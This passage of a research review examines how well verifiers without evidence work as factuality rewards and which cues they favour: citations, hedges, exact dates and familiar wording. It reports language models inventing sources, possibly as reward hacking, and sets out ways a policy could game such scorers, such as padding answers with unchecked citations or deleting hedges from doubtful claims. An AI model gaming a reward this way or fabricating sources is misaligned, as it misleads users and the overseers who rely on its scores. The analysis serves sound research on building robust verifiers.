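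All three researchers work at Hosho, a company. Before the experiments, they wrote down predictions with 83 testable clauses, and they tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions about the gap on LLM-AggreFact were among those that held. The researchers kept this record in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they wrote it.

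The size of that gap doesn't carry over directly to distilled verifiers. LLM-AggreFact labels claims by whether a particular document supports them, so even a judge with perfect factual knowledge would make mistakes without the document. A teacher that searches the web or Wikipedia gives verdicts closer to the truth, so stored knowledge should help its student more. These judges also weren't trained on verdicts, so a student could learn cues that they didn't use.

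Another of the study's experiments, on question answering, suggests that such cues may exist. A judge given the question, the answer and the relevant background scored 0.852. It scored 0.645 without the background, and 0.790 with only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and mark down anything different, though they note that the prompts also differed in wording. It is still odd that the judge did so well without the question. Some answers may have restated enough of it to be checkable. The judge may also have recognised wrong answers by their form, if they looked different from the right ones.

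### Acting on a blind judge's reports

A judge's mistakes matter more when another system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had language models write 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. A judge given only the response listed apparent faults, and the model that wrote the response then revised it. A separate program counted how many requirements the revision met.

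The responses met 84 percent of the requirements before revision and 70 percent after models revised them using the blind judge's reports. Models that were simply told to revise reached 87 percent, and models given reports from a judge that had seen the instruction reached 88 percent. Revising with the blind judge's reports fixed about as many unmet requirements as revising without reports (90 compared with 98), but it also made the responses fail 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without reports. In a smaller run of three rounds, the share of requirements met fell after each round, from 85 percent to 73, 71 and 68 percent.

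This experiment measured how well models follow instructions, and the judge didn't know what the instructions were. A loop on 300 factual questions is closer to fact-checking. Its judge saw the question and answer but not the background, and the share of correct answers fell from 77 to 73 percent. The share also fell to 74 percent when the model was simply told to revise, so the result does not show that the judge's blind reports did extra harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, blind reports lowered the share of correct answers by between six and seven points in each of three runs, while reports written with the background raised it by 15 or 16.

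The loops changed the answers but not the models' weights, and the judge gave written reports instead of a reward. The results show that acting on feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant information can make answers worse, but they don't show how quickly a policy in training would learn to exploit such a judge.

### Models without search against pipelines with it

In a real fact-checking pipeline, the evidence is whatever a search returns. In the test mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues compared verifiers with and without search and got different results on the two benchmarks.

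On VeriFastScore's test data, six models without search accepted between 69 and 97 percent of the unsupported claims, while five earlier search-based systems accepted between 38 and 64 percent. On FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels, four of the six models without search had a higher macro F1 than all five search-based systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 without search, and the best of those five scored 69.3.

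Four of the search-based systems ran on GPT-4.1, which Zheng and colleagues also tested alone. On VeriFastScore, adding search reduced the share of unsupported claims that GPT-4.1 accepted from 74 percent to between 55 and 64 percent, and macro F1 rose slightly. On FaStFact-Bench, three of the four systems accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone, but all four had a lower macro F1. This may be partly because each system extracts its own claims, and the benchmark grades only those that match its list. Claims from the four search-based systems matched the list much less well than those from GPT-4.1 alone, so the scores cover partly different claims.

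Better use of search closed most of this gap. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted about 89 percent of unsupported claims on each benchmark when it worked alone. After Zheng and colleagues trained it to search when unsure, it accepted 42 percent on VeriFastScore and 36 percent on FaStFact-Bench. Its macro F1 of 74.1 on FaStFact-Bench was the highest in the comparison. Training and search changed together, so the improvement isn't due to evidence alone.

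The models without search in this test accepted too many claims, whereas the blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' study rejected too many. On LLM-AggreFact, those judges flagged 43 percent of supported claims without the document and 15 percent with it. The two studies used different prompts and claims, and either difference could push a model without evidence towards "yes" or "no". Training on verdicts could correct a general bias towards either answer.

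### Obscure subjects and real-world claims

The broadest test of checking without evidence is the benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues, which compares 18 methods on nine datasets. Their own method, INTRA, probes the middle layers of a language model. At each of these layers, it combines the activations for all the words of a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A regression then merges the estimates into one score.

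Scores differ widely between kinds of claim, which the earlier averages don't show. The table shows five of the datasets on the same scale, where guessing would score 50. The first three columns of scores use Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompted versions are instructed to reason briefly and answer "true" or "false".

| Claims | INTRA probe, no search | Prompted, no search | Prompted, with search | GPT-4.1, no search |
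|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| PopQA (includes little-known subjects) | 89.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Wild Hallucinations (subjects not on Wikipedia) | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact (real-world claims in 25 languages) | 57.1 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

Search made the most difference for claims people had made in public. It added 21 points to the prompted model's score on X-Fact and almost 12 on AVeriTeC. Two things may exaggerate this benefit. Without search results, prompted models refused to answer, or did something similar, for up to 58 percent of non-English claims. Fact-checkers had also already investigated the public claims, so a search could return the published verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier research that found such leaks for most of the false claims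 in one dataset.

Wild Hallucinations is the closest of these datasets to a distilled verifier's task because a grounded verifier produced its labels. Llama did better than one might expect on its obscure subjects, predicting the labels slightly better without search than with five search snippets. This difference may reflect the snippets, or a small model's ability to use them, more than the value of evidence in general.

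PopQA records how many Wikipedia page views each subject gets, so methods can be compared by subject popularity. INTRA outperformed the other methods in all five popularity groups, including the most obscure. A simpler method, which scores a claim by how probable the model finds its exact words, did better on more popular subjects and failed on the rarest. It seems to depend on the model's familiarity with the subject, while INTRA can use something else.

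That advantage may not reflect general knowledge of what is true. INTRA was trained on other PopQA claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues used different subjects and question templates for training and testing, so the probe could not have memorised those in the test set. It could still have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, or how to read facts that the model stores but fails to use when prompted. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

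Little of INTRA's advantage on PopQA carried over to the eight datasets it had not trained on. It beat the prompted Llama model by 16.5 points on PopQA, but by an average of only 1.3 points on the other eight. With Ministral 8B, it led by 22.5 points on PopQA and trailed by about 2 on the rest. An older probe in the benchmark ranked claims about cities almost perfectly, at 99.9, but scored only 56.3 on Wild Hallucinations. A distilled verifier could lose a similar share of its advantage on claims unlike those it trained on.

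## Experiments on citations as a sign of support

A verifier that does better than guessing when it is given no evidence may be using stored knowledge, surface cues or both. Citations are a convenient cue to test because an experimenter can add or alter one without changing the claim. They are also very easy for a policy to produce, and the policy in the earlier example of 1,000 claims raised its score by producing them.

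### Four properties of a citation

Suppose the first sentence of an answer says that King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215 and ends with "(British Library)". The sentence has a citation, but it isn't well formed because it names no document a reader could look up. Adding an author, a title and a year would fix the form, but the document might still not exist or might not support the claim.

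A scorer that receives only the text can detect whether a citation is present and what form it takes. It may also be able to identify a cited source as real if the source is a famous book or paper. To judge whether the source supports the claim, it would need to have learned the source's contents in training, which is likely only for well-known works.

A citation doesn't show that a claim is true, since a true claim can cite an invented source and a false claim can cite a real source that contradicts it. Grounded verifiers give no credit for a citation itself, so a student distilled from one learns to reward citations only if cited claims passed more often in its training data. Almost all the experiments on citations used other scorers, such as general-purpose judges and human readers. They can show which properties of a citation affect a scorer, but not how strongly those properties would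 affect a distilled verifier.

### How often models invent sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most detailed study of the subject. Naboulsi pre-registered it, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying any model. Its 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but little-cited works, and a third have no correct source, so any source a model offers for those is invented.

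Twelve open models answered every question under four different prompts, producing 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. The models came from three families. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and versions from three later stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The cited works were checked for existence using bibliographic databases, then a language model with web search.

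An estimated 34 percent of post-trained models' answers contained an invented source, and this rose to 74 percent when the prompt asked for at least two citations. In base models, the same request lowered the share from 9 percent to under 1 percent, mainly because they stopped citing anything. When the prompt asked post-trained models for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share was 45 percent, so length explains only part of the rise.

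The number of citations also explains part of the gap between post-trained and base models. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its sources is invented, so an answer with five sources has more chances to fail than an answer with one. When Naboulsi later repeated the analysis with three more models, adjusting for citation count reduced the odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. This ratio measures how much more the request for citations affected post-trained models than base models. One of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit the pattern. It invented sources in 72 percent of answers when asked for citations, up from 48 percent.

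Naboulsi expected invented sources to increase fastest on questions about little-cited works if post-training had taught models to invent sources because sources earn reward. A model probably can't recall these works, and an honest answer would admit it. Invented sources rose from 5 percent of answers to those questions in base models to 57 percent after the last stage, but they increased about as steeply on well-known works. The odds ratio for the predicted difference was 1.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The test had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen models that chance was 83 percent, and the odds ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

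Most of the increase in invented sources appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model imitates example answers. Compared with base models, the odds of an invented source were 10 times higher after that stage and 17 times higher after each of the later two. Imitation involves no reward model, so a reward probably didn't directly cause most of the increase. Simple instruction-following could also explain the result of the prompt experiment, since a model that complies with a request for sources but can't look any up will make some up. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

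The percentages are rough. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to validate the automatic checks. In a sample of 150 citations, chosen to include many invented ones, the checks caught 78 percent of the invented citations, and 78 percent of those they called invented really were. Partway through the run, the language model that did the checking also became more likely to call citations fabricated, and it stayed that way. This did not appear to affect some training stages more than others, so comparisons between stages are more trustworthy than any single rate. The checks never returned the label for a real work that does not support the claim, so the study does not measure whether citations support their claims.

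### A scorer that could see only citations

To find out what a careless reward would favour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four features of an answer: how many citations it has, whether they follow a standard format, and whether the author names and the venues look plausible. The model had no information about whether any source existed. Its training data were 14,400 answers from one group of models, half of them from post-trained versions. On 3,600 pairs of answers from a different family, it preferred the post-trained answer 85.8 percent of the time.

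The registered plan included a control in which the two answers could differ by at most one citation. The preference fell only to 78.8 percent. But the base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final model 1.31, so this control still allowed the most common contrast, one citation against none. Naboulsi noticed this afterwards and added a test, not in the plan, that used only pairs with equal citation counts. In that test, the preference was 51.6 percent, close to chance. Naboulsi concluded that the preference model rewarded the number of citations and that plausible formatting added almost nothing.

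The evidence that citation count matters is strong, but the evidence that formatting doesn't is weaker than the figure suggests. Of the 904 pairs with equal citation counts, 856 were ties, and counting each tie as half a win pulls the result towards 50 percent. About 95 percent of the base model's answers had no citations, so most ties were probably between two answers with no citation formatting to compare. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the post-trained answer 38 times. Citation count accounts for nearly all of the overall preference in this dataset, but formatting might still matter when both answers have citations.

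The preference model also seems to have learned simply to tell post-trained answers from base ones. If so, the experiment shows that citation count is enough to separate them, and that a reward for citations would favour the models that invent more. It doesn't show that reward models in use have learned the same preference. A distilled verifier learns from verdicts, so if a policy's most cited answers were also its least accurate, a high citation count could lower their scores.

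### What human readers prefer

Reward models often learn from people's choices between two answers, so it matters whether people reward citations that they haven't checked. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from language models with web search. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer wins depend on the difference between the two answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so each one-unit increase in the normalised difference in citation count multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.23.

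For about 800 of the conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the statement it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the statement and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also have been better in ways the statistical model didn't include.

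Similarly, *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a research platform for scientists and AI systems, reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher scores, even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

*SciArena* (2025) found that researchers voting on scientific answers, who could open the sources, behaved differently and clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right statements. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons while controlling for length, content and the variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in variety raised it by 1.8. Adding a new source usually increases both measures, so the researchers may mainly have disliked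 answers that kept citing the same few works.

A distilled verifier could have some of the bias that Search Arena found, even though it learns from verdicts rather than votes. Developers often build the student from a model already post-trained on human preferences, and training on verdicts may not remove the bias.

### Judges shown altered references

Hou and colleagues also ran a matched-pair test on language models that judged answers without access to the sources. They damaged the reference list of one answer in each of 169 pairs of scientific answers, leaving the text unchanged. In separate versions, they changed every publication year to a future year or a wrong past one, shuffled the words within each title, or swapped the web addresses between references.

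Changing the years or shuffling the titles made all four judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the altered answer. When a judge had preferred an answer in both presentation orders, shuffling the titles made the judge choose the other answer in at least one order 36 to 46 percent of the time.

Swapping the addresses made much less difference, lowering the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was statistically clear for just two judges, even though every swapped link led to the wrong page. Each title, year and address still looks normal after the swap, so a judge that can't open the links has little evidence that they are wrong.

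The results for years are harder to explain. Every judge penalised wrong past years more heavily than future years, even though a future year is obviously impossible. Older dates may have made the sources look outdated, or the judges may have recognised some of the works and known when they appeared. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges relied on the references being valid.

These judges were instructed to consider "appropriate use of citations", so marking down a damaged list was reasonable. A distilled verifier's score should not change in the same test, because damaging the list did not affect whether the answer's scientific claims were true.

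More citations don't always raise a judge's score. In the larger dataset, Skywork, a judge trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of additional citations, with the variety of sources held fixed. Llama was 2.1 points less likely, and two other judges showed no clear effect. All four were more likely to choose answers with more varied sources.

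Earlier work had described an "authority bias", in which judges tend to trust answers with references whether or not the references are useful. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) set out a test that adds book citations, website references or quotations from famous people. But *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found no benefit from appending genuine references to answers judged by GPT-4o-mini, or from spreading references through the text in a standard academic format. The judge often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score because of them. The effect of a citation therefore depends on the judge and on how the citation fits into the answer, so a developer would have to measure it for each distilled verifier.

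### Recognising real works without looking them up

A scorer with enough stored knowledge could assess more than a citation's form and detect that the cited work doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models do this from memory. Its benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and others with one of 14 kinds of error, from made-up authors to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

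The models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of the false entries and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught the same share but flagged 70 percent of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5 percent of the real entries but missed more than half of the false ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

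Most models caught nearly all the placeholder author names and nonexistent venues, which look wrong to anyone familiar with the field. They did worst on entries that swapped authors between two real papers or got a title slightly wrong. These entries look valid, and a model can reject them only if it has memorized the exact record.

A model's stored knowledge of references also ends at its training cutoff. GPT-5.1 flagged 76 percent of real papers from 2024 and 2025 as false, compared with 41 percent of older ones. Seven other models flagged between 60 and 89 percent of the recent papers. Opus 4.7, which has one of the latest cutoffs, flagged 7 percent of them, about the same as its rate for older papers in a run from the same month. Kim and colleagues could not establish whether the models with late cutoffs recalled these papers from training or were better at allowing for gaps in their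 knowledge. If a model that often flagged recent papers supplied the reward, a policy would score higher by citing older, familiar works, even when a recent paper was the right source.

With database lookups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent of the false entries, but its false alarms rose from 13 to 43 percent of the real ones. It tended to flag a work as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps. In a two-stage system, a rule-based program checked each entry first and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet. This system also caught 99 percent of the false entries, with only 4 percent false alarms. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

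A probe might recover knowledge that a model fails to use when prompted. Naboulsi tested this on Tülu-3-8B, the smallest model family in the study, with two probes trained on different data. One was trained on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. On held-out statements of the same kind, it ranked a true statement above a false one 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It ranked real citations in the model's own answers above invented ones 43 percent of the time, within the range of probes trained on shuffled labels.

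The other probe was trained on citations and scored 89 percent on citations from different questions. A control based on how readily the base model cites anything for a question scored only 52 percent, so question difficulty does not explain the result. The control doesn't rule out that the probe picked up typical features of the model's invented citations, such as certain kinds of title. Because computing power was limited, the test used only a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the registered test on a 70-billion-parameter model never ran.

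The general probe's failure suggests that a distilled scorer that learns to separate true claims from false ones may be no use for separating real sources from invented ones, even though both tasks seem to be about truth. Developers who want a scorer to do both would probably need labels for each task.

Even a reliable check that a reference exists does not show whether it supports the claim. Goyal's Stanford course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, rewarded a policy for references that a database search could confirm. Invented references fell from 85.5 to 76.7 percent, but on one niche question the policy began citing famous papers on a different topic.

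### Whether the source supports the claim

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a test with 624 pairs of claims and sources on 25 topics, and deliberately put errors into about 60 percent of the original claims. One pair cites a calculus textbook for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook exists and covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Across the benchmark, 98 percent of the links worked and 79 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 18 percent supported the claim. The support rate is low by design, but it shows that many relevant sources can fail to support the claims that cite them. A scorer without the source can often guess from a title whether a work is relevant, but that guess would be a poor guide to support here.

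Judging support was difficult even with the sources available. Eight language models acting as judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The cheaper judges did about as well as the most expensive. Two of the judges may have had an advantage because they were among the six models that proposed the labels treated as correct, which a person then reviewed.

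Two judges of citations can have the same F1 score but make opposite errors. Suppose 100 citations support their claims. One judge accepts 90 of them, along with 50 other citations that don't support their claims. A stricter judge accepts 60 of the 100 and no others. Both have an F1 of 0.75. If their verdicts were used as a reward, the lenient judge would reward a policy for many bad citations, while the strict one would withhold reward for many good ones. Leung and colleagues found this kind of difference between judges with similar F1 scores. They argue that reinforcement learning would amplify it, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

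The choice of grounded verifier therefore affects what a student learns about support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that the reported share of unsupported citations also depends on which verifier checks them, and proposes calibrating each verifier against human labels before trusting its verdicts.

Some rewards deliberately give credit for form. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a citation reward of 0.6 × F + 0.4 × S, where F measures whether the cited passages support the statements and S measures the structure of the citations. An answer with flawless structure and no support could earn up to 0.4 out of 1. When training compares several answers to the same prompt, the incentive to improve structure fades once all of them are well structured. If F came from a scorer that ignored the evidence, the policy could keep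 increasing its reward by producing whatever the scorer mistook for support.

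## Experiments on hedging, specific detail and familiar wording

Adding a hedge or an exact detail often changes a claim, whereas adding a citation does not. "King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215" would be false if he had granted it on another day that year, but "in 1215" would still be true, and "may have granted" could be true even if he had granted it in another year. Different scores for these versions can therefore be justified, and an experiment has to separate justified differences from a bias toward certain words. As with citations, researchers have mostly tested other scorers (prompted judges, reward models trained on people's choices, and probes), and a distilled verifier might respond more strongly, more weakly or in the opposite direction.

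### How a hedge could raise or lower a score

The false claim in the Magna Carta reply was that the charter stayed in force until John's death. A hedged version would be that it "may have stayed in force" until then. The grounded verifier's handling of the hedge partly determines what a student learns from such sentences. Both versions are rejected if the hedge is ignored, but the hedged one might be accepted as a possibility if it is scored literally.

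The extraction step might also skip the hedged sentence because it makes no definite statement. The reply would then have two claims, both supported, so its precision would rise from 2/3 to 1 even though the reply would still mislead the reader. The effect on the combined score described earlier depends on how many claims the median answer makes. If the median is two, the score rises from 0.8 to 1. If it is three, the score stays at 0.8, and if it is six, the score falls from 0.57 to 0.5 because the reply now makes fewer claims. A student that scores whole answers could learn to favour hedges when the median is two, but a student trained on single claims would learn nothing from the skipped sentence because it never received a verdict.

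The policy's use of hedges can also affect the student's scores. Suppose the grounded verifier ignores hedges, but the policy hedges when it is unsure, so that 85 percent of its plain claims are true and only 50 percent of its hedged ones. When the student can't settle a claim from stored knowledge, its best score is then 0.35 lower for a hedged claim than for a plain one. A policy trained on that score would gain by deleting "may have" from its doubtful claims, which would make its answers more confident but no more accurate.

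A scorer trained on human preferences could also score the plain version of the false claim higher, because raters who didn't know when the Pope annulled the charter might well choose the answer that sounded more certain.

At least one paper guards against the opposite problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares captions claim by claim, and it penalizes hedging to stop them from gaming the judge by hedging everything. Each caption may contain some hedges without penalty, and longer captions may contain more. Each hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39 percent. The developers didn't tune the size of the penalty, so it doesn't indicate how much the judge would otherwise reward hedging.

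### Judges and reward models that penalise hedges

Most matched-pair tests have found that hedges lower the score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five prompted judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases of doubt or confidence to the answers, and human annotators checked the results and made them sound natural. The judges also received reference answers, so they could assess correctness without relying on the phrasing.

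The table shows the results for 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written, 844 of them correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
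| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedging made four of the five judges reject more answers, both right and wrong. Llama-3-8B rejected many more wrong answers when they contained a hedge, but only because it rejected most hedged answers. GPT-4-turbo rejected slightly fewer answers when they were hedged. Confident phrases also made most judges accept fewer correct answers, though the effect was usually smaller than that of hedges.

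Larger models were generally less sensitive, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers still fell by 19 points. It fell by only 6.6 points for correct answers from another system. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", resemble a refusal, which may explain part of the effect.

Hedging barely changed human raters' accuracy, which was 87.3 percent for plain answers and 87.0 percent for hedged ones on 100 of the items. The raters had the reference answers too, so this doesn't show how hedging affects people who can't check the facts, as is often true of people who supply preferences for training a reward model.

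In the benchmark, judges also chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When neither response had a hedge, Llama-3-8B chose the correct one 77.0 percent of the time. When only the correct response had a hedge, this fell to 46.8 percent. GPT-4o's rate fell from 93.3 to 88.3 percent. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's responses over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's.

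Reward models are closer to distilled verifiers, because they usually score an answer without a reference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions about knowledge and reasoning, presenting the same answers both plainly ("The answer is") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is"). A good scorer would rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong answers. All five models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was hedged.

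Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each model's highest-scoring answer. A reward model that used these labels sensibly would give its highest score to the "high" label when the answer was right and to the "low" label when it was wrong. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and correctness ranged from 0.001 to 0.35 across the five models.

Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in each model's activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, then removed it. Afterwards, every model ranked plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions where it hadn't. The models therefore already had some information about which questions they had ranked correctly, but the penalty for hedging had hidden it.

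A scorer might also penalise hedges because they add words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty removes hedges along with other text, but doesn't test this directly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report that cues of confidence and length changed judges' verdicts even when the judges compared identical summaries.

A student could inherit this penalty on hedged claims from its starting model, just as it could inherit a preference for citations. If the grounded verifier accepts hedged claims easily, training on its verdicts would make the student more likely to accept them too. The student could therefore end up either favoring or penalizing hedged claims, and two students trained on the same verdicts could differ if they had different starting models.

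### Exact details on famous and obscure subjects

A precise claim is never more probable than a vaguer claim that follows from it, which might suggest that a calibrated student must score the precise claim lower.

The student verifier estimates how often claims written in a certain way have passed, so the presence of a date is itself evidence. Language models may give exact dates mainly for events they know well, in which case a claim with an exact date could be more likely to pass than a typical claim with only a year. That evidence loses its value once the policy starts adding dates to raise its score.

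The correlation can also be reversed. Suppose precise claims pass 95 percent of the time for famous subjects and 50 percent for obscure ones, where the policy often guesses, while vague claims pass 85 and 70 percent of the time, respectively. Half the claims about each kind of subject are precise, and the student can't distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones. If famous subjects make up 80 percent of the training claims, 86 percent of precise claims pass, compared with 82 percent of vague ones, so the student learns to favour detail. If famous subjects make up only 20 percent, the figures are 59 and 73 percent, and the student learns to penalise detail.

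A student that recognised famous subjects could learn both patterns and apply each where it holds. Without that ability, a student trained on the first mixture would reward a policy for adding invented dates to biographies of obscure abbots.

Changes in training data may already have reversed the effect of another cue, answer length. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

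*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes the closest test of detail, a study of vagueness. It used 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. A language model rewrote an answer to each question in vaguer terms, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. The study compared these two rewrites so that both versions had the rewriting model's style. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the human preference.

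Four reward models disagreed with people on more than half of these pairs and chose the vague version considerably more often than people did. Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose it more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less in the training data because they are harder to prove false.

That explanation could apply to grounded verifiers as well, since a search is less likely to find evidence against a vague statement. But the vague answers in this study make many broad claims, while the specific answers make a few detailed ones, so a preference for covering more topics could produce the same result. The people were also judging which answer was better. A factuality score measures only truth, so a verifier's scores could differ from their preferences and still be correct.

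Matched-pair results also need careful interpretation because they often report how frequently one version scores higher, not by how much. If two texts differ only in a date and the date adds 0.01 to the score, the version with the date scores higher every time. A cue can therefore determine which version scores higher in nearly every matched pair, even if it has only a small effect on ordinary text, where many things vary at once.

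Group Relative Policy Optimization can enlarge a small effect in the same way, because it rescales rewards within each group of answers. If two of eight otherwise identical answers include an exact date, a bonus of 0.01 for the date produces the same training signal as a bonus of 0.30.

An experiment on dates could keep truth fixed more strictly as the detail increases. A true series might say that John granted Magna Carta in 1215, in June 1215 and on 15 June 1215, and a false series would use the same wording with 1225. A student model that has learned the year should score the true claim above the false one at each level of detail. If its scores rise in both series as the dates become more exact, it is giving higher scores for the detail itself.

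### Familiar wording and the limits of stored knowledge

True statements about well-known subjects appear in many places in similar words, so familiar wording can predict a supported verdict. That may be why scoring claims by word probability worked better for popular subjects in Vazhentsev and colleagues' benchmark. A distilled verifier could also learn to rely on familiar wording, which would make it more likely to accept errors that many people repeat.

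In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat familiar falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are now old, but a model trained to predict human text still learns the mistakes that people repeat. A grounded verifier could find a page that corrects the mistake, while the student distilled from it would have to remember the correction.

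Familiarity can apply to a kind of source as well as to a particular sentence. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers share features, as do untruthful ones, and that a language model can learn these features and use them to separate truth from falsehood on other topics. In support, it reports that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on subjects outside that set. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like stored knowledge is recognition of how reliable people write, and a policy could imitate that way of writing.

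In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's ability to separate true statements from false ones depends on wording. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or using the inverted word order of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Magna Carta, King John granted"). They then trained new probes on each altered set, and separately asked the language models whether each statement was true. They tested ten models from four families.

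To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), this is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text improbable. For OLMo, a model with public training data, statements with lower perplexity also tended to contain word sequences that were common in that data.

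With the original wording, each method used on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a simple true statement above a false one at least 96 percent of the time. Performance declined as perplexity rose, whether the method used activations or the model's own answers. It also declined at about the same rate on benchmark questions that the model could answer correctly, so a correct answer in the usual format didn't guarantee that the model could still tell true from false when the wording changed.

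Larger models were not reliably better. Haller and colleagues used two kinds of probe, and the ranking from the more flexible one worsened most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, and hardly at all for Gemma-3 4B. When they asked the Llama models directly, the larger ones did slightly better.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain all the results. Translation damaged the ranking more than the other changes did, although it didn't measurably raise perplexity. Negating the statements had almost no effect on the more flexible probe. Some subjects, such as electrical engineering, held up better than US history despite having less familiar wording. Haller and colleagues conclude that simply adding more text on a topic may not make knowledge of it more robust. They also note that some of their changes, such as punctuation noise, seldom occur in ordinary use.

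These results show that the models became worse at ranking unfamiliar statements, but they don't show whether the models also gave those statements lower scores. Suppose a student gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.1 to a false one in ordinary wording, but 0.5 to both in unusual wording. A policy could then raise its reward by using unusual wording only for its doubtful claims. If the student instead gave low scores to everything in unusual wording, the policy would learn to use stock phrases throughout. Developers would need to check the scores as well as the rankings to know which behavior to expect.

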